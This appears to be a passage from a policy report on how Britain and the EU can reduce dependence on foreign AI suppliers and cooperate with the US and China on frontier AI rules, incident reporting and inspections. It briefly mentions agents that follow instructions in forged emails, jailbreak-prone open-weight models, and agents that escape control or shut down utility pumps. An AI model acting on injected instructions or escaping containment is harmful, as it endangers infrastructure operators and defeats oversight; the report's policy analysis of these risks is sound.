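|---|---|---|---|
| A British or European model | A foreign government cuts off a service | The developer needs new foreign chips | Defenders may have a weaker tool than attackers |
| A second supplier | One company withdraws or breaks down | Both suppliers answer to the same government | Two companies hold the data and two sets of passwords need protecting |
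| A stronger contract | The provider changes its product or prices | The provider's home state gives a binding order | Customers may rely on a promise the provider cannot keep |
| A downloaded open-weight model | Any hosted service stops | The organisation has no machines or staff to run it | The organisation must supply its own filters, tests and repairs |

#### Domestic models

Governments often call this aim technological sovereignty, meaning control over the technology a country depends on. In June the European Commission announced a package of measures to encourage it, including support for open-source AI. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced that they would design the country's first "fully sovereign" advanced model. Both plans must have been in preparation before the Anthropic order, but the order gave their supporters an easily understood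 example.

Full independence is a long way off. Mistral trains its models in France on American processors, and Thales UK belongs to a French group. Some national projects begin with a foreign model. RUSI notes that Singapore's project is building on Alibaba's Qwen, so it could inherit any flaws in the Chinese weights.

A domestic model does not have to be the best in the world to be useful as a reserve. One that can read maintenance reports and draft letters would keep many offices working, but it would be a poor replacement for Mythos in finding software flaws. A government that made its essential services use only a weaker domestic model would give up some protection against attackers every day to be safer in a rare emergency.

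#### Several suppliers

Adding a second supplier is the quickest remedy, and it would have worked in June, because the order named only Anthropic's models. It would help less if a government restricted the whole industry. If a firm has a 4% chance each year of losing any one American supplier for reasons specific to that company, and a 2% chance that Washington cuts off all of them, then a firm with one supplier has about a 6% chance of losing its service. With two American suppliers, the chance falls to about 2.2%, almost all of it from the risk that Washington cuts off both. To reduce the risk much further, the firm would need a supplier from outside the US, such as a French company, rather than a third American one.

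The two models also need separate tests. An agent that ignores a forged email when it runs on one model may follow its instructions on the other. An attacker who can disrupt the first supplier's service could then force the firm to switch to the weaker model.

#### Contracts

Contracts can require notice of changes, a period in which the old version stays available, and help moving data elsewhere. In 2025 Microsoft went further by promising European customers it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services there. The promise has some value because a government may hesitate to give an order that a large company will fight.

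But no contract allows an American company to ignore a valid American order while the case continues. Anthropic disagreed with the June letter and still switched its models off the same day. A lawsuit over the 18-day shutdown would probably have outlasted it. Compensation could help a customer afterwards, though many contracts excuse a supplier that was obeying the law.

#### Open-weight models as a reserve

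A downloaded model is the only one of the four that no foreign government can switch off. The organisation should keep the file on its own storage instead of relying on being able to download it in an emergency, because the main download sites, GitHub and Hugging Face, are also American.

CEPS wants the EU to place duties on sites that host model files, since a dangerous file has to pass through them to reach most users. The rule might keep some unsafe models from careless users, but it could also deprive European firms of models they hold in reserve, and determined attackers would find a copy elsewhere. Requiring sites to label files and pass on warnings would carry less risk of firms losing access than requiring sites to remove files.

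A firm that keeps an open-weight model in reserve also takes on that model's weaknesses. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, and some have been much easier to hijack or jailbreak than American ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that the EU's Code of Practice encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards and documentation before they release an open-weight model, because they can hardly monitor it afterwards. The firm therefore has to read the documentation and run its own tests while its usual service still works.

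Those tests can be modest if the reserve model does less than the original. The Yorkshire water company, for example, could use a small open-weight model to summarise maintenance reports during a shutdown, with no access to email, passwords or pump settings. Engineers would order the parts and adjust the pumps themselves. The company should practise the switch to the reserve at least once a year, partly to check whether its engineers still know how to do this work.

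## Agreeing rules with the countries where models are made

Britain and the EU need agreements with the American and Chinese governments on what those governments will require of their AI companies and what they will tell other countries. Those governments could act before a laboratory in California loses control of an agent during a test, or one in Beijing publishes a model that is good at hacking. A reserve model helps a water company when its usual AI service disappears, but it does not prevent these events.

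### What only the home state can do

The country where a model is made can send inspectors into the laboratory during training. It can also seize records, make engineers give evidence and block the model's release before it reaches another country. The EU's AI Office can demand much of the same information from an American company, but if the company refuses, the office can punish it only within Europe.

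Governments sometimes let foreign officials obtain evidence directly from companies on their territory, mostly to investigate crimes. Since October 2022, British police investigating serious crimes have been able to order American communications companies to hand over messages, and American investigators have had a similar right in Britain. Each government made this possible by removing obstacles in its own law, but the arrangement does not let AISI examine OpenAI's unreleased models.

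The country where a model is made will not necessarily use its powers to protect foreigners. The US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models in June because of its own security concerns, and in September it wanted to test new models before Britain did.

### What the United States requires

The US federal government relies mainly on companies' consent. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists five companies that have agreed to let CAISI test models before release: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. After Anthropic revealed Mythos's hacking abilities in April 2026, the White House considered making government review compulsory, but its June executive order kept review voluntary.

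On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a further voluntary accord, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump compared it to a constitution, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Independent audits could still produce useful evidence, but a European regulator would have to ask the company for a copy.

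California has gone further with its frontier AI law, S.B. 53, which has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and, when they release a model, explain how they assessed its risks. All developers covered by the law must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

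The large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries are valuable because they cover models that have not reached any market, which is where the AI Act is least clear. But the law provides for sharing incident reports with American authorities, not with EU or UK authorities.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, far less than the AI Act allows. The state's legislators added a requirement for outside audits and then removed it, according to CSIS, so a company only has to disclose whether it used outside evaluators. Illinois has since approved a law that requires such audits.

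These state laws may not last. The Trump administration has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and wants Congress to override them. If it succeeded without putting similar duties into federal law, Europe would lose some of the few binding American rules on how developers manage these risks.

### What China requires

China regulates AI services for its own public more strictly. Since August 2023, a company whose chatbot could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering it to people in China. Under a 2024 technical standard for testing these services, companies check at least 4,000 samples of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. They also put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable.

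Most of the risks in that standard concern content, such as political subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A model could meet the standard and still be very good at breaking into a British company's network. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a developer has not offered to the public in China, so they do little to control what happens inside a laboratory.

China's proposed export controls could affect foreign users more directly. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft applies to deploying restricted models overseas, but not to giving foreigners access through a website, app or API. It exempts technology that is already public, and it offers simpler licensing for open-source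 exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk explains in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The ministry listed preventing misuse among its aims, and the draft would require a check before publication that Britain and the EU cannot impose on Moonshot. But it could also make data security worse. If Beijing refused a licence for Moonshot's next model, the Leeds firm could not run that model on a British server, but could still send the water company's maintenance reports to Moonshot's API. The firm would also lose a possible backup model.

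A British request to delay a model's release would carry more weight if Chinese officials were already reviewing the release. They might agree to wait while software makers repaired a flaw that also affected Chinese companies, but they would have less reason to if the flaw mainly threatened Europe.

### Five ways to cooperate

Governments could cooperate in several ways, listed here from the weakest to the strongest:

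| Form of cooperation | What a British or EU authority would gain | What the home state would have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Shared test results | Findings on models it could not test itself | Foreign officials learn what its companies' models can do |
| Incident notification | Early warning of an attack or escape | It discloses embarrassing failures quickly |
| Mutual recognition of evaluations | It can rely on a good test done elsewhere | Foreign testers' findings count under its own law |
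| Common standards | Competing companies face the same limits | It can no longer relax its rules alone |
| A treaty with inspections | A right to check laboratories and data centres abroad | Foreign inspectors enter some of its most valuable companies |

#### Shared test results

National AI institutes formed an international network in 2024. The founding members included Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan and Singapore, but not China. In an early joint exercise, several institutes tested the same Meta model and found that small differences in method, or in how they hosted the model, could change its scores. Shared scores are therefore of limited use unless the institutes also share how they obtained them.

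On 9 November 2026, the signatories of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format in a public repository. It lists nine national signatories, including Britain, France, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026).

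The word "non-sensitive" excludes the hacking test results that defenders most need, namely which flaws a model found and how it exploited them. No government will put those details in a public repository. Britain and the United States can exchange them through their intelligence agencies, but sharing them with all 27 EU countries would be harder.

#### Incident notification

After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments took only five months to agree a convention on early warning of nuclear accidents. If radiation from an accident could affect other countries, the state where it happened must tell them. An equivalent convention for AI would put this duty on the American government, for example, as well as on OpenAI. The government could report only the incidents it knew about, so a domestic law would also have to require companies to tell it about them.

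Those laws set different deadlines and cover different incidents. Suppose an American AI agent shuts down the French water company's pumps, and its developer finds out on 1 March. If the developer had signed the EU's Code of Practice, it would have to tell the AI Office by 3 March if the disruption was serious and irreversible. New York's frontier AI law sets a limit of 72 hours and California's usually 15 days, but the shutdown might not count as a reportable incident under either. CSIS found that American state bills define catastrophic risk by many deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, while the EU includes disrupted infrastructure. None of these rules requires the authorities to warn Britain, even if the Yorkshire water company uses the same agent.

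The Paris signatories saw value in classifying incidents the same way and sharing information about serious ones, but they promised only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". This is cautious, since the measure would require little from governments and would have been useful after the Hugging Face break-in, when the Commission spent months asking where the EU had been affected.

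#### Mutual recognition of evaluations

The EU and the United States accept each other's inspections of medicine factories. They began doing so fully in 2019, after spending about five years assessing each other's inspectors. A similar agreement on AI could let the AI Office rely on a CAISI test instead of repeating it, which would help because the office has so few evaluators.

California's law applies this idea on a small scale, since the state can let developers report incidents under a suitable federal standard instead of its own. Agreement between countries would be harder. CAISI concentrates on national security and has no reason to check whether a model manipulates European voters, a systemic risk under EU law. Its leaders also answer to an administration that promotes American AI abroad. The AI Office would therefore need to see CAISI's underlying results and keep the right to run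 its own tests.

#### Common standards

Regulators already agree on much of what a developer should do. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals, from American state bills to the EU's Code, and found that all nine call for companies to write a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess risks and reduce them. They differ in which models and harms they cover.

Countries find it hardest to agree on how much risk is too much. The Paris declaration leaves this to each country's authorities, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits. The French group CeSIA said it lacked enforcement power. Companies that signed did promise to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They also acknowledged the danger of people removing the safeguards from open-weight models, but the most capable of these models come from Chinese developers,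 none of whom signed, so this will not affect them.

A standard that the US government could accept would probably look much like what the biggest companies already do. CSIS found that the strictest American bills failed, while those that mirrored industry practice became law. Such a standard could still raise careless companies to the level of careful ones.

#### A treaty with inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member state demand an inspection of a suspected site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No state has ever used this power, partly because making such an accusation is very damaging politically. In September a candidate to lead the United Nations called for AI regulation similar to that for nuclear weapons, according to the headline of AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

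Inspectors could probably find a large training run. Training a model with 10^26 operations in 100 days takes about 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed. The chips, cooling and other equipment would draw roughly 40 megawatts of electricity, which is hard to hide from satellites and power companies. The inspectors could then check the company's records and ask how it contains its AI agents.

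They would have little chance of finding a finished model on two rented servers. A treaty of this kind would therefore work much better against risks from large laboratories than against the risk of criminals using a downloaded copy of Kimi. More efficient training would also gradually reduce the number of dangerous projects big enough to spot.

### Who is proposing what

Finland and Norway started the broadest initiative, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). In it, the leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked companies for compulsory testing before release and independent evaluation. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when models reach dangerous capabilities. The 21 September list of leaders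 did not include those of Britain, France, the United States or China, but it remained open to others.

Canada's plan for a Technology Stability Board is more specific. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the board would evaluate models before release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The prime minister, Mark Carney, compared it to the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair. The comparison is useful because the United States and China both belong to the Financial Stability Board, which agrees standards but cannot make binding rules. Its members review whether each has adopted the standards.

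But the Financial Stability Board does not inspect banks; national regulators still do that. A board that tested AI models itself would need laboratories, specialists and access to the companies' most valuable secrets. It would be quicker for the board to agree on the tests and for AISI, CAISI and other institutes to run them. On 3 December, Solomon said something needed to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). In September, though, he had suggested that Canada was not taking the lead internationally.

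The UN's plan is less detailed. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also wanted shared regional pools of AI chips for poorer countries. Sharing chips could win support for the framework from governments with no leading AI companies to regulate. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to complete the work.

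Britain may have the best chance to bring the two home states together, because it holds the G20 presidency in 2027 and both are members. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety and security that year. After the Paris meeting, the government also said it wanted to take international AI standards to the G20, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 decides by consensus and cannot pass laws, but its leaders created the Financial Stability Board at a London summit in 2009. A board like Canada's is therefore a more realistic aim for one presidency than a treaty with inspections.

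### American objections

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (The Canadian Press (2026), *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). He has also called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence a "hoax". On a more practical level, his administration objects that international regulation would slow innovation. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, replied that well-designed rules create the trust that innovation depends on (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

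Her answer may persuade a company that wants to sell to cautious hospitals, but it does not address Trump's objection to foreigners having a say over American companies. The sponsors could answer that objection better by pointing to the summer's incidents, in which agents crossed borders and Hugging Face, an American company, was among the victims. Incident notification would give the US government warnings from abroad without giving an international body any control over American models.

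The June order also weakens the argument from innovation, since the US government was willing to shut off a leading American model when it saw a security risk. Its dispute with the EU is therefore partly about who makes such decisions, so it seems very unlikely to let international inspectors replace American ones.

The EU hopes that Trump's position has weakened since the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen sees a chance to discuss global rules with Congress but expects this to take time. Virkkunen is pursuing the subject through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

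The election helps more with American law than with a treaty. Congress can write testing and reporting duties into a bill, though Trump could veto it. But Congress cannot negotiate with other countries in the president's place, and a formal treaty also needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. A federal law requiring incident reports would still help Europe a lot, because it would ensure that someone in Washington had the information to share.

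### Whether Europe can set the rules alone

Some Europeans hope to manage without American agreement by relying on what the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect" in 2012. If the EU has the strictest rules and a company needs its customers there, the company must comply in Europe. If making one product for everyone is also cheaper than making two, it will follow the EU's rules everywhere.

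Microsoft did something similar when the EU's data protection law came into force in May 2018, giving consumers worldwide the law's main rights, including the right to see, correct and delete their data. Once Microsoft had built the tools for Europeans, offering them to everyone else cost relatively little. But Microsoft extended these rights voluntarily, and a customer in Texas could not go to a European regulator if the company withdrew them.

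Meta launched a separate version of its Meta AI assistant in the EU in March 2025. European users could only chat in text, while Americans could also create images. Meta said it had not trained the model on EU users' data. A feature like image generation is easy to switch off for one region, so Meta had no reason to change the American version because of European rules.

Security measures also differ in whether a company can limit them to Europe. A company can add a filter, store data locally or show a warning only in Europe, as DeepSeek agreed to do in Italy. But it cannot protect a model's weights from theft, or contain an agent during a test, for Europeans alone. The AI Act's duties on development are therefore the most likely to change what American companies do everywhere.

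It is difficult to separate the EU's influence on American state laws from other causes. The laws resemble the EU's Code, but both also resemble the voluntary commitments that leading companies made in Seoul in May 2024. The EU is also wary of acting alone. Uuk cites a New York Times report that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to tighten regulation, given the economic and political costs if other countries did not follow.

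Moonshot meets neither condition for the Brussels effect when it publishes weights, because it needs neither European sales nor a separate European version to do so. Britain may still benefit from EU rules it had no part in writing. If the AI Office makes OpenAI contain its agents better, British hospitals will be safer too, although OpenAI will report to the AI Office, not AISI.
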